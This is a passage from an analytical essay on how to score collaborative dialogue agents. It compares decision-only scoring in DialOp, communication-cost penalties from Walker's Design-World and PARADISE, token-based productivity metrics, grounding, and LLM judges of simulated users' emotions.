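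Suppose the penalty is 2 points and the travellers' favourite flights land twelve hours apart, which lowers their score by 8 points. One traveller could switch to a flight at the same price that lands at the same time as the other traveller's, but it would clash with a work meeting. If missing a meeting lowers the score by the meeting's importance, the switch gains 6 points when the importance is 2 and loses 1 point when it is 9. The assistant can see the meeting but has to ask how important it is. The answer can change the decision, unlike the answer to a general question about whether the traveller has any other preferences.

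Travellers don't have to treat an important meeting as fixed. In the printed human game, both travellers gave up an evening meeting for a $50 flight on the same day. One of them had called the meeting "pretty important" but thought the price and the chance to arrive close to a friend could make up for missing it.

The assistant can propose a flight to one traveller or a pair of flights to both. Each traveller sees how their own flight scores on price and missed meetings. When the proposal covers both travellers, they also see how close together the two flights arrive. The game ends when both accept the same pair.

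### Finding the best decision

A computer can find each of these optima by trying everything.

| | Assignment | Planning | Mediation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | Two organisers with equal roles | Assistant and user | Assistant and two travellers |
| Who can propose | Either organiser | Assistant | Assistant |
| What they choose | A matching of 8 reviewers with 8 papers | 3 of 39 sites, in order | One of 30 flights for each traveller |
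| Possible decisions | 8! = 40,320 | 39 × 38 × 37 = 54,834 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Normalised score | Share of the optimum | Position between worst and best | Position between worst and best |

These numbers grow quickly. Twenty reviewers and twenty papers allow about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ matchings, and ten travellers with 30 flights each allow about $5.9 \times 10^{14}$ combinations. Larger games are still possible because the utility is a sum. For matchings, let $a_{ij}$ be the fit of reviewer $i$ for paper $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if the matching pairs them and 0 if it doesn't. The problem is then to choose the $x_{ij}$ that give

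$$\max \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}x_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } i, \quad \sum_i x_{ij} = 1 \text{ for every } j$$

The two constraints require that each reviewer gets one paper and each paper gets one reviewer. The assignment problem is an integer linear program, which a standard solver can solve.

Some preferences in Planning don't fit the sum exactly. If someone wants to visit at least one museum, a second museum adds nothing, and no fixed weight on museums can express that. With 54,834 itineraries, the program can score each one as a whole. A solver for a much larger city would need extra variables to track such preferences.

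*Let's Have a Conversation* applies the same approach to a simplified version of a problem San Francisco faced, choosing new start times for its schools. The benchmark uses ten schools with three possible times each, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ schedules. An LLM plays a parent, a school principal or a transport coordinator, whose preferences are written as a utility function. The function scores a schedule on the largest number of students who start at the same time (a stand-in for the cost of buses), the average change from current start times, and the times at particular schools. Another LLM has to find a schedule that this person likes.

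### Why the decision might be enough

Scoring the decision is attractive mainly because the score is graded. Lin and colleagues argue that the distance from the optimum gives a signal about the skills behind the decision: asking the right questions, sharing the right information and coordinating efficiently.

A related game shows what a benchmark can miss without grading. *Collaborative Problem-Solving in an Optimization Game* (Jeknić, Duchnowski and Koller, 2025) puts two players in a house with six rooms and coins in every hallway. The players see the same rooms but different coins. They have to agree on a round trip that visits every room once and collects the highest combined number of coins. This is the travelling salesman problem with coins to maximise instead of distance to minimise. There are only 60 different round trips, so a program can easily find the best one.

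Jeknić and colleagues tested four versions of an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They added a record of what the partner had said about their coins, then a list of the rooms already agreed on, and finally an exact solver. Each version played 100 games against itself. They counted how many games ended in a valid round trip and how many ended in the best one.

| Agent | Valid trips | Optimal trips |
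| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM alone | 71 | 28 |
| With a record of the partner's coins | 65 | 25 |
| With a list of agreed rooms as well | 86 | 17 |
| With a solver as well | 98 | 45 |

The agent with the list of rooms made more valid trips than the LLM alone, but fewer optimal ones. A graded score could show whether the list helped overall. Suppose an invalid trip scores 0, an optimal trip scores 1, and every other valid trip scores a share $q$ of the optimum. The LLM alone would average $0.28 + 0.43q$ and the agent with the list $0.17 + 0.69q$, so the agent with the list would score higher if $q$ were above 0.42. That seems likely, given that even a random matching in the game with Ana, Ben and Cy scores 0.69 of the optimum. In that case, ranking the two agents by their proportion of optimal trips would put them in the wrong order.

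Scoring the decision also removes the need for a judge, as an answer key does. Lin and colleagues say on the project's website that this lets them evaluate assistants automatically. *Let's Have a Conversation* adds that human evaluations are hard to repeat, because the people who tried one agent may not be available when a better one comes out. With simulated decision-makers, its researchers could run nearly 3,500 conversations.

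Their results also help to show that a score for the final decision can measure the benefit of a longer conversation. They had the same agent help decision-makers in either a single exchange or a full conversation, and scored only the resulting schedule, not what the agents said. The agent found the best possible schedule 17% of the time in a single exchange, even though the decision-maker tried to give all the relevant information at the start, and 65% of the time in a full conversation.

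Scoring the final decision also lets agents talk however they like. The human players in DialOp used many strategies. Some users volunteered what they wanted, while others waited for the assistant to narrow the options with questions. Some pairs built a plan from partial proposals, and others backtracked when something better came up. In Assignment, some pairs read out everything they could see and decided at the end. A designer who gave points for questions or short messages would have favoured some of these strategies before knowing which worked best.

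Counting message types would have been misleading here. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 to label messages by what they did, such as sharing information, asking for it, explaining a choice or revising an earlier statement. Human annotators gave the same labels to 88% of a sample of 106 messages. The message types in conversations between a person and GPT-3, an LLM from 2020, showed no major differences from those in conversations among people, but the conversations with GPT-3 led to worse decisions. A score based on how often agents ask, share and explain would have rated the two groups as roughly equal. This is good evidence against scoring a conversation by its message types, but weaker evidence against judging conversations at all, because Lin and colleagues did find differences when they read the dialogues. The model asked vague questions, ignored requests and invented flights.

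The remaining advantage is that researchers can generate new games. Most dialogue benchmarks have a fixed set of test conversations, which a model may have seen in training. DialOp can create a new table, city or calendar for every game, so a model can't know the answer in advance. Researchers can also make a game larger, or keep its structure and change its theme, to see whether an agent's skills carry over. And they can run as many games as they need for a precise average. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, for example, the average of 100 games has a standard error of 0.015, and the average of 900 games has a standard error of 0.005.

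Jeknić and colleagues had no such supply in their self-play tests. They made six houses by hand, so each house came up about 17 times in 100 games, and an agent that had difficulty with one house could fail there repeatedly. Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) released the code that generates the DialOp games, along with text and web interfaces for playing them, in *The DialOp Environments*. Their instructions listed the code for self-play evaluation as "coming soon", so other researchers could generate new games but could not yet rerun the published evaluation.

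A large supply of games is useful only if the games require conversation. Lin and colleagues describe a filter for this in Assignment but not in Planning or Mediation, where a silent assistant might do fairly well. In Planning, it could choose three cheap sites close together, since every user has preferences about price and travel. In Mediation, the price generator raises any price below $50 to $50, and at least five of each traveller's 30 flights can be expected to cost that. A silent assistant could look for two such flights that land at about the same time and conflict with few work events. The published comparison with a random proposal doesn't show how well these strategies would work. A silent assistant would be a better baseline, and the program could compute its score just as easily.

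### Preferences that the designer wrote

The argument depends on the designer knowing what the users want, which is possible because the designer wrote their preferences. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, crediting the generated preferences with giving them "full knowledge of user preferences". With real travellers, the solver would have no $\theta$ to use.

The score is therefore objective in a limited sense. The program computes exactly how well an itinerary satisfies $\theta$, so anyone who runs it will get the same number. But $\theta$ itself reflects the designer's choices. In the flight example, avoiding a three-hour gap between arrivals wasn't worth missing a meeting of importance 9, because the penalty for the gap was 2 points per hour. If the designer had set the penalty at 4 points per hour, missing the meeting would have been the better decision.

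A defender of the method can reply that the particular preferences don't matter much, because the assistant has to discover them by talking, as it would with a real person. If it can do this for thousands of users with randomly generated preferences, the skill should be useful with others. Lin and colleagues also tried to make the situation realistic by hiding the exact weights and letting users react to concrete proposals. They paid some of their human players a bonus of up to $2, depending on how close the decision came to the optimum, so those players had a reason to care about preferences that weren't their own.

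This reply works best for people who already know what they want. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that people often construct their preferences over time. *Let's Have a Conversation* makes a similar point about school schedules: a parent may discover which compromises are acceptable only after seeing a real proposal. Yet both benchmarks fix the utility function before the first message, so a conversation can reveal preferences but can't change them. Suppose a user arrives wanting to visit a museum, then realises from the assistant's description of a boat trip that they would enjoy it more. In DialOp, the museum would still be worth the same number of points, and choosing the boat trip could lower the score.

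## The case for subtracting the cost of talking

A score for the decision alone is the same whether a pair finds the best plan in five messages or fifty. Lin and colleagues report that players of DialOp's reviewer game who read out everything they could see had exceptionally long dialogues. The length did not lower their scores. People who want to subtract a communication cost would say that these players did worse than a pair that reached the same matching quickly, because talking takes time and attention that people could use for something else.

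Sending messages is only part of the work in a conversation, so subtracting points for each message, though it seems the obvious method, leaves some of that work out. A longer message can save the listener from having to work out what a shorter one implies. Marilyn Walker built a simulation in the early 1990s to study this trade-off.

### Furnishing a two-room house

In Walker's simulation, Design-World, two artificial agents must agree on four pieces of furniture for a study and four for a living room. Each agent has twelve pieces, worth between 10 and 56 points each. Both know what every piece is worth, but at the start each knows only which pieces it has itself. A plan's score is the total value of its pieces. *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning* shows a finished plan worth 434 points, when eight pieces could be worth at most 448.

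The agents exchange formal messages, which the program also translates into English. Bill might propose putting the green rug in the study. Kim can accept by moving on to propose a green lamp, or reject the rug by proposing something better.

The agents can also forget. Each agent's memory is a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 locations, and each new fact goes a short step away from the previous one. To retrieve a fact, an agent searches outwards from its current location, up to a fixed distance called the attention limit. Walker varied this limit from 1, where an agent can use little beyond what it has just heard, to 16, where it can use everything it knows. Repeating a fact stores another copy, which makes it easier to find. An agent can't reason with facts beyond its reach, so it may overlook a valuable couch or propose a rug that it has already used.

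The performance of a pair is the score of the plan minus the cost of all the work that both agents did:

$$\text{performance} = \text{plan score} - c_m \times \text{messages} - c_i \times \text{inferences} - c_r \times \text{retrievals}$$

Here $c_m$, $c_i$ and $c_r$ are the penalties for sending a message, making an inference and retrieving a fact from memory. Adding up both agents' work follows the principle of *least collaborative effort*, the idea that people in a conversation try to minimise their combined effort rather than their individual effort. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs proposed it in 1986.

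*Experimentally Evaluating Communicative Strategies* (Walker, 1994) deducts 1 point for each message, 1 for each inference and 0.01 for each retrieval. Suppose two agents reach the 434-point furniture plan with 8 messages, 20 inferences and 5,000 retrievals. They lose 8 + 20 + 50 = 78 points and keep 356. A second pair reaches the same plan, but these agents also remind each other what each piece is worth, which doubles the messages to 16 and cuts the retrievals to 3,000. They lose 16 + 20 + 30 = 66 points and keep 368, so they score higher even though they sent twice as many messages.

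### When redundant messages help

Walker had reason to expect results like this. In 55 conversations from a financial advice radio show, about 12% of the utterances told listeners something they already knew or could have inferred. In one conversation, the host says that a tax credit will come to $400, the caller checks the figure, and the host confirms it. A few turns later, the host says again that they have $400. Walker suspected that such repetition helped people whose attention was limited, though it would be a waste if the best conversation were the one with the fewest messages.

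To test this, she compared three conversational strategies. In the minimal strategy, agents only made and answered proposals. In the second, one agent in the pair also restated each agreement and its obvious consequence, such as that Bill no longer had the green rug. In the third, both agents justified every proposal by stating how many points the piece was worth, which their partner already knew.

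Walker also varied the task. In the standard version, an invalid step, such as using the same rug twice, earned no points. In another version, one invalid step made the whole plan worthless. In the last, the agents had to agree on the reasons for each choice as well as the choice. She ran 100 dialogues for each setting. The table shows the attention limits at which the two more talkative strategies did significantly better or worse than the minimal one, after subtracting all costs.

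| Task | Restating consequences | Giving reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Worse at 1 to 5 | Better at 3 and above |
| One mistake voids the plan | Better at 3 to 6 | Worse at 1 and 2, better at 5, 6, 7 and 11 |
| Agents must agree on reasons | Worse at 1 and 3 | Better at 2 to 11 |

Restating consequences helped when a single mistake was disastrous, because an agent that had just heard the rug was gone was less likely to use it again. In the other two tasks it made performance worse, partly because the repeated facts displaced more useful ones, which the agent could no longer retrieve. Giving reasons helped in the standard task because the listener no longer had to search its memory for the value of the piece. This greatly reduced the searching done by agents with wide attention, which had the most memory to search.

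Using fewer words doesn't always make collaboration more efficient. These agents lost a point for every extra message, but some messages made up for the lost point by saving the listener work or preventing a mistake.

The results may not carry over directly to LLMs. Walker's agents followed hand-written rules, whereas an LLM can usually reread the whole conversation. But an LLM is often talking to a person, whose attention is limited.

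### Changing the price

In later experiments, Walker varied the costs. She ran 200 dialogues per setting and grouped the attention limits into low (3 and 4), moderate (6 and 7) and high (11 and 16). The table shows how giving reasons compared with the minimal strategy.

| Task | Prices (message, inference, retrieval) | Low attention | Moderate attention | High attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
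| Standard | 0, 0, 0 | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Standard | 1, 1, 0.01 | No difference | Better | No clear difference |
| Standard | 10, 0, 0 | Worse | No difference | Worse |
| Agents must agree on reasons | 0, 0, 0 | Better | Better | Better |
| Agents must agree on reasons | 10, 0, 0 | Better | Better | Worse |

The first two rows are the best evidence in Design-World for subtracting costs. When everything is free, performance is just the score of the plan, and giving reasons made no difference to it. A benchmark that scored only decisions would therefore rate the two strategies as equal. With prices of 1, 1 and 0.01, agents with moderate attention did significantly better when they gave reasons, because they reached similar plans with less work. (The benefit is less widespread than in the 1994 experiments, which used the same prices.)

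In the third row, each message subtracted 10 points, as much as the least valuable piece of furniture is worth. Giving reasons then became a mistake for agents with low or high attention, even though the agents and the house had not changed. The penalty mattered less when agents had to agree on their reasons, because stating them then improved the result enough to outweigh even this penalty for agents with low or moderate attention.

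In the standard task, low-attention agents that restated consequences scored lower even when messages were free, because the repeated facts crowded out the facts they needed to think of other options. This supports the argument that any talk that matters will affect the decision. But only a charge can capture talk that wastes effort without confusing anyone, because that waste doesn't show up in the decision.

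### Letting users set the weights

Walker chose the penalties in Design-World herself. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed estimating them from what users say about the system. It started from an earlier comparison of two telephone agents that gave train times. One agent asked callers to confirm each detail ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?"). The other included what it had understood in its next question and relied on callers to object if it was wrong. The first succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and the comparison offered no way to decide which difference mattered more.

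PARADISE uses the formula

$$\text{performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

where $\kappa$ measures success, each $c_i$ is a cost such as the number of utterances, and $\alpha$ and $w_i$ are weights. $N$ converts each measure to standard deviations above or below its average, so that quantities in different units can go into one sum. For train times, $\kappa$ is the proportion of details that the caller and the agent got right, such as the departure city, after the same correction for guessing as in games with one right answer.

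To find the weights, researchers ask people to use the agents and rate their satisfaction. They then use linear regression to find the weights that best predict the ratings from success and costs. With these weights, they can score further conversations without asking users for more ratings.

Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data from sixteen users, eight for each agent.

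| Average per conversation | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success ($\kappa$) | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings | 27 | 10.1 |
| User satisfaction (1 to 6) | 2 | 3.5 |

The regression gives success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78. Agent A is 0.24 standard deviations above average on success and 0.69 above average on repairs, so its performance is

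$$0.40 \times 0.24 - 0.78 \times 0.69 = -0.44$$

Agent B's score is 0.44, which is higher than agent A's even though agent B succeeds less often. With so few users, the difference isn't statistically significant. The ranking also depends heavily on the weights, and agent A would score higher if the weight on repairs were below about 0.14.

The total number of utterances has no weight in this example because it was so closely correlated with the number of repairs (0.91) that it added almost nothing to the prediction. Leaving it out is good statistical practice, but it could mislead anyone who used the formula for a different agent. An agent that needed no repairs would lose no points however long it talked. Walker and colleagues warn against applying a fitted formula to other agents or tasks until researchers know which factors generalise.

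They also acknowledge that $\kappa$ doesn't distinguish a good solution from a better one. An agent gets no more credit for finding an express train than a slow one, even though finding the express may take a longer conversation. They suggest replacing $\kappa$ with a measure of success designed for the task. The normalised score of a decision would work as that measure, and researchers could then compare how much users value a better itinerary with how much they value a shorter conversation.

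*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review of evaluation methods, calls PARADISE a widely used baseline but adds that researchers now use it much less in practice because sophisticated chatbots are too complex for it to assess well.

### A cost without a number

For a decision $W'$ and a series of messages $m$, DialOp's formal objective is

$$\max_{W',\, m} \; R_\theta(W') - \sum_t C(m_t)$$

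where $C(m_t)$ is the cost of message $t$. But Lin and colleagues never give $C$ a value, and neither their reported scores nor the human players' bonuses include it. The length of the human dialogues therefore reflects the players' own patience, not a trade-off that the game asked them to make.

Leaving out the cost of talking doesn't change the outcome of their main comparison. The conversations with GPT-3 were longer and less successful than those between people, so a penalty for length would only have widened the gap. The penalty matters when the longer conversation leads to the better decision, as in *Let's Have a Conversation*, where the agent found the best school schedule far more often in a full conversation than in a single exchange.

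Setting $C$ requires choosing a unit, and the averages for human pairs in DialOp show that this choice matters.

| Task | Messages | Words | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment | 18.4 | 169 | 8 min 9 s |
| Planning | 9.0 | 142 | 10 min 56 s |
| Mediation | 10.9 | 119 | 7 min 15 s |

Planning takes the fewest messages of any task but the most time. A penalty per message would encourage players to pack more into each one, and a penalty per minute would also count the time they spend reading and thinking.

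The penalty per message would also have to differ between tasks. In the invented city with the jazz cellar and the palace, the best itinerary is worth 9 points, so nine messages at a point each would cancel its whole value. In Assignment, where the total is the sum of eight fit scores of up to 100 points each, the same penalty would hardly matter.

### The same quality at 70 times the cost

Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, apply the idea to people working with recent LLMs. They call a session a *productive success* if it produces good work at a low cost in conversation and a *costly success* if it produces good work at a high cost. Their score for a session is

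$$P_z = z(Q) - z(C)$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the finished work, $C$ is the cost, and $z$ converts each to standard deviations from the average for that task. The cost is the number of tokens the user wrote plus half the number the agent wrote, because people read faster than they write.

None of their tasks has a computable best answer. An LLM rated the finished work from 1 to 5 using a written rubric. Two of the researchers also rated some of the same work. Their ratings correlated with the LLM's at 0.68 on one dataset and 0.74 on the other, and with each other at 0.81.

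The first dataset, from the Collaborative Gym platform, has 112 sessions of travel planning, 69 of analysing tables and 47 of writing the related-work section of a research paper. The main analyses use the 184 sessions that produced a finished piece of work. For the second dataset, 42 university students each used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large collection of chatbot conversations and present the result as a chart.

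Among sessions that produced travel plans with the top quality rating, the shortest used 854 tokens and the longest used 60,324, about 70 times as many. A score based on quality alone would treat these sessions as equal. This is a strong argument for measuring token use, although two extreme sessions are weak evidence about typical ones.

Longer sessions went with better work in some tasks and worse work in others.

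| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
| --- | --- |
| Related-work writing | +0.55 |
| Travel planning | +0.27 |
| Table analysis | −0.13 |
| Chart-making | −0.48 |

Imai and colleagues' formula comes close to the universal length penalty that they conclude would be unfair to tasks like related-work writing, where further discussion may be useful. If the correlation between quality and cost is $\rho$, a session that costs one standard deviation more than average will, on average, be $\rho$ standard deviations above average in quality. Its expected productivity is therefore $\rho - 1$, which is negative unless the correlation is perfect. For related-work writing, that is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45. (This is approximate because the published correlations are between ranks.) Longer sessions thus tend to score below average even in the task where they produced the best work.

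Imai and colleagues checked whether their rankings depended on how they measured cost. They raised the weight on the agent's tokens from 0.5 to as much as 2, and also tried counting turns or only the user's words. The resulting session rankings correlated with each other at 0.70 or higher on the first dataset and 0.91 or higher on the second. The 0.70 is less reassuring than it looks because all the rankings share the same quality ratings, so two of them would have a correlation of about 0.5 even if their cost measures were unrelated to each other and to quality. The checks also didn't vary the most important weight, that of cost relative to quality, since one standard deviation of cost always cancels out one standard deviation of quality.

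The researchers then compared the most and least productive quarters of the sessions. In the most productive quarter, 44% of the agent's turns contained a probing question, compared with 27% in the least productive. Users also made fewer repairs in the most productive quarter, 0.22 per session compared with 0.83. Imai and colleagues take this to mean that agents should clarify early so that users don't have to correct them later. That is plausible, but agents asked the same number of probing questions in both groups, 1.81 per session. The share was higher in productive sessions because they had fewer turns, as expected when the score penalises length. A better test would be to instruct some agents to ask questions early.

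### Who sets the price

Scoring only the decision amounts to setting the penalty for talking at zero, so it doesn't avoid the problem of choosing one. A limit on length also implies a penalty. Wang and colleagues' cap of six rounds sets no penalty for the first six rounds and an infinite penalty after that.

A designer can choose the cost per message, as Walker did, but Design-World gives no reason to prefer 1 point to 10. She notes that the results depend on how large the costs are compared with the values of the furniture. For real users, the right cost depends on the person and the occasion. Someone planning a honeymoon may be happier to talk for an hour than someone rebooking a cancelled flight at the airport.

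Asking users seems fairer, but the result depends on what they are asked to rate. Imai and colleagues looked at how users' ratings varied with cost among sessions of similar quality. In the Collaborative Gym sessions, higher cost went with lower satisfaction (a correlation of −0.24). In the chart-making task, higher cost went with students' greater confidence in their work (+0.41). Weights fitted to satisfaction would therefore penalize talk, while weights fitted to confidence would reward it. The two results come from different tasks, which may explain part of the contrast, and the second comes from only 42 people. The other four ratings showed no significant relationship with cost.

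The remaining option is to base the penalty for talking on the data, as Imai and colleagues do by measuring token use in standard deviations. The penalty then depends on which other sessions are in the sample. If the standard deviation is 10,000 tokens, an extra 10,000 tokens cancel out one standard deviation of quality. Adding a few very long sessions could double the standard deviation, and the same 10,000 tokens would then cancel out only half as much. A session's score could therefore rise because other sessions in the sample were longer.

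Dividing the score by the number of tokens or messages, as *MASBench* does when it reports performance per 1,000 tokens, avoids having to decide how many points each is worth, but it can reward bad decisions. In the game with Ana, Ben and Cy, a pair that exchanges one useless message and scores 170 points earns 170 per message. A pair that needs two messages to reach the optimal 225 earns 112.5 per message, although most people would send one more message to gain 55 points.

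A dialogue score also depends on whose effort it counts. Walker adds up the work of both agents, which makes sense for a team of equals. When one party is a program, its inferences may cost its operator money, but the user only has to wait briefly. Imai and colleagues therefore count what the user has to write and read, not how much the model computes. In self-play there is no user, so the number of tokens is only a proxy for how much the conversation would try a user's patience.

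Researchers don't have to settle on a single price to take cost into account. They can report the decision score and the cost separately, along with the price at which the ranking would change. For two systems with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ that use $n_1$ and $n_2$ messages, this break-even price is

$$p^* = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{n_1 - n_2}$$

In the reviewer game, reading out all ten visible cells raises the total from 170 to 225, so it is worth doing if each message subtracts less than 5.5 points. Agent 2's single message about Ben achieves the same 55-point gain, so it is worth sending if the deduction is less than 55 points.

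## The case for judging the conversation itself

Two conversations can have the same outcome and length and still leave people feeling very different. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, found this in a collection of emotional support conversations. Among successful conversations that lasted exactly 23 turns, they compared the intensity of the help-seeker's emotions at the start and end on a five-point scale. Some people improved much more than others. A score based on the outcome would rate all these conversations equally, even if it subtracted a penalty for every turn.

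People who want to judge the conversation itself argue that it can go well or badly in ways that don't change the decision. The participants may misunderstand each other, or an assistant may ignore what someone says or treat one person less fairly than another. Emotional support is an easy case for this view, because its whole purpose is to help someone feel better. It is less obvious why the quality of the conversation should matter when two organisers match reviewers with papers.

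Suppose the two organisers in the invented game accept the optimal matching, with Ana on paper 2 and Ben on paper 1. A week later Ben withdraws, and agent 2 has to find a replacement alone. Agent 2 can't see Ana's row, so it knows she could move back to paper 1 only if agent 1 explained that she fits that paper best and moved only to make room for Ben. The conversation scores 225 with or without that explanation. Someone who prefers to score decisions could add the second decision to the game, but only if the designer had thought of it.

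### Knowing that you agree

The psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues studied how people establish that they have understood each other, a process they called *grounding*. On their account, what a speaker says becomes shared knowledge only when the listener gives some evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a relevant reply or a repetition. The two continue until both believe they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. Someone taking down a phone number may repeat every digit, whereas a nod is enough for most small talk.

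If agent 2 says that Ben is far better on paper 1 and agent 1 answers "OK", agent 2 can't tell what agent 1 has concluded. If agent 1 instead asks whether Ana should then move to paper 2, agent 2 can see the conclusion and correct it if it's wrong. The human players in DialOp checked their understanding with each other in this way. In one printed game, a player was about to assign a reviewer, Joseph, to one paper, then remembered that the partner had asked for him on another. The partner confirmed this, and they went back to the earlier plan.

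Schlangen's *grounded agreement games* make this work necessary, because the players must also agree on whether they have completed the task. In the reviewer game, each organiser could privately report whether the accepted matching is the best one. Two organisers who found the best matching by luck wouldn't know it. But agreeing on whether they succeeded can't replace the goal of finding the best matching, because a pair that picked at random and always reported failure would be right five times out of six.

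Lin and colleagues write that their tasks also require players to reach mutual understanding. DialOp enforces this only in part. Players must all formally accept the same proposal, so they know what they have chosen. They may still have different ideas about why they chose it or how good it is, but these differences don't affect the score.

Agents can even understand each other in a language that people can't follow. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) describes two programs that learned to identify objects in pictures by talking to each other. They came close to human success rates by drifting from natural language into a contrived one. The paper concludes that such tasks need measures of meaning as well as a completion rate.

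### What went wrong with GPT-3

Lin and colleagues read the conversations between people and GPT-3 and found several kinds of failure that a final score can miss. GPT-3 is much weaker than current models, so these conversations are more useful as examples of what can go wrong than as evidence of how often it goes wrong now.

| What the assistant did | When it lowers the final score | When the final score misses it |
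| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored a request | The user has to accept a plan without the thing they wanted | The user repeats the request until the assistant complies |
| Agreed to one plan, then proposed another | The other plan is worse | The other plan is as good or better |
| Invented a flight | The traveller turns down a good flight while waiting for it | The traveller ends up with an equally good real flight |
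| Made a proposal after asking only one traveller what they wanted | The flight clashes with something important to the other | The flight happens to suit the other |

One traveller asked not to fly on Friday. Human players sometimes had to repeat requests like this, and GPT-3 still ignored them. If the assistant books a Friday flight, the traveller may miss an important event, which lowers the score. If the traveller asks four times and then gets a suitable Thursday flight, the score is the same as if the assistant had listened the first time. A penalty for each message would lower the score, but by no more than it would for four useful messages.

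Broken promises are harder to detect from the final decision. Lin and colleagues saw the model commit to one course of action and then propose something entirely different. If the new proposal is better, the score goes up, even though the user has less reason to believe the assistant. Invented flights were also a major source of frustration and made the assistant hard to rely on, but the program can't score a flight that isn't in the game, so an invented flight can't be part of the final decision.

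The mediator's failure to consult one traveller raises a problem of fairness. The utility in that task is a sum over both travellers, so a pair of flights that takes 5 points from each scores the same as a pair that takes 10 from one and nothing from the other, if the flights in each pair arrive equally close together. The designer could detect the uneven split from the decision alone by also reporting the worse-off traveller's score. But the chosen flights cannot show that the assistant asked only one traveller what they wanted.

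In principle, the ignored traveller can refuse, because both have to accept the final proposal. That protection was weak in the trials with GPT-3, because the model often got stuck making similar proposals, and Lin and colleagues told participants to accept the best one they could get when this happened. Acceptance in those games therefore didn't show that anyone was satisfied.

The final score also doesn't show how much the assistant and the user each contributed, so a patient user can make a poor assistant look better than it is. Scores were lower still when a model also played the user, and Lin and colleagues suggest that human users had partly compensated for the assistant's failures by volunteering information and keeping the conversation on track.

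### Why counting messages didn't help

These failures don't show that any measure of the conversation would be an improvement. Lin and colleagues tried a simple one, using GPT-4 to label messages with eight types.

| Type | What the message does |
| --- | --- |
| Share | Gives information, such as a preference |
| Query | Asks for information |
| Affirm | Agrees, or shows that the speaker has understood |
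| Explain | Justifies an action, such as choosing a museum because the children would like it |
| Meta | Discusses the task or strategy, as in "I have sent a proposal" |
| Revise | Corrects an earlier statement |
| Miscellany | Anything else, such as a greeting |
| Proposal | Formally proposes a decision |

Lin and colleagues drew up the list of message types after reading a few dialogues, starting from categories that linguists commonly use. GPT-4 then labelled the messages, using two hand-labelled dialogues as examples, and could give a message more than one type. When people checked its labels for 106 messages from six dialogues, they agreed on 88% and disagreed on 13 messages. Lin and colleagues judged GPT-4's label a reasonable alternative in 7 of those 13, which would raise the share of acceptable labels to 94%. With so few messages, the 88% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage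 points, and probably more because messages from the same dialogue tend to resemble each other.

The labels did differ between tasks. In Assignment, players shared information twice as often as they did anything else. In Planning and Mediation, where each player has a different role, they were more likely to ask questions or discuss what the other player could see. But the labels looked much the same for GPT-3 and human assistants, even though their decision scores differed.

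More accurate labels wouldn't have solved this, because good and bad messages can have the same type. "Do you have any other preferences?" and a question about how important a particular meeting is are both queries. A message that offers an invented flight would count as sharing information. An assistant that agrees to add a garden and then leaves it out sends an affirmation followed by a proposal, and so does an assistant that includes the garden.

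To tell these messages apart, a judge has to compare each one with the facts and with what people said earlier. Researchers can ask people to do this, but reading long conversations is slow and expensive. Recent benchmarks mostly use an LLM instead, so it is important to check how closely its judgements match people's.

### Scoring a simulated user's feelings

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, reward a system for the user's emotions as well as for completing the task. They argue that a system can complete the task and still give the user a bad experience, and that a pleasant manner doesn't guarantee success. Before each reply, their system labels the user's emotion with one of seven categories, such as satisfied, fearful or abusive. It also chooses one of five attitudes for the reply, such as compassionate or enthusiastic.

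A program that simulates the user is the judge. It reads the system's reply and produces the user's next message together with an emotion, which counts as +1 if it is positive, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is negative. A frightened or angry user may not become happy whatever the system says, so the reward compares several possible replies at the same point in the conversation:

$$r = \frac{M(e) - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

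Here $M(e)$ is the value of the emotion that follows a reply, and the mean and standard deviation are over all the replies tried at that point. If the system tries four replies, and three leave the simulated user neutral while one makes it dissatisfied, the mean is −0.25 and each neutral reply gets a reward of 0.58. If instead one reply satisfies the user, one dissatisfies it and two leave it neutral, the neutral replies get a reward of 0. A neutral reply can therefore get a positive reward when the alternatives are worse on average.

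Feng and colleagues report that training with emotion signals improved task success and users' sentiment ratings overall, though it had mixed effects on how accurately the system conveyed information. In the logs of their human evaluation, they found the main differences where the system repaired a misunderstanding, asked for clarification or closed the conversation. Repair and clarification are forms of grounding, so a reward for emotion seems to have affected more than politeness.

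The human evaluation is a useful check on the finished system but weaker evidence about the judge, because a system can improve overall even if the simulated user often reacts to individual replies differently than a real person would.

### Losing points for silence

*CollabBench* (2026) tests agents in two cooperative games. In one, two players search a house for objects and bring them to the right place. In the other, they cook and deliver onion soup. The LLM DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the agent's partner, with a profile that gives it a personality and a style of play. One partner is anxious and repeatedly checks things and asks for confirmation.

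The benchmark measures efficiency by the number of steps in the house or the number of points in the kitchen. It also rates the agent from 0 to 5 on each of three qualities:

- *Helpfulness* is whether the agent understands what its partner needs and gives clear, usable help.
- *Trustfulness* is whether it responds to requests and reports important developments promptly.
- *Empathy* is whether it adapts to its partner's personality and offers support when the partner is uncertain or frustrated.

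The judge is again DeepSeek-V3.1. It reads the game in segments of three actions, starts each segment at 5 points and deducts 1 to 3 points for every fault. For each quality, the score for the whole game is

$$S = 5 - 0.8\,\frac{V}{n} - 0.8\,G - P$$

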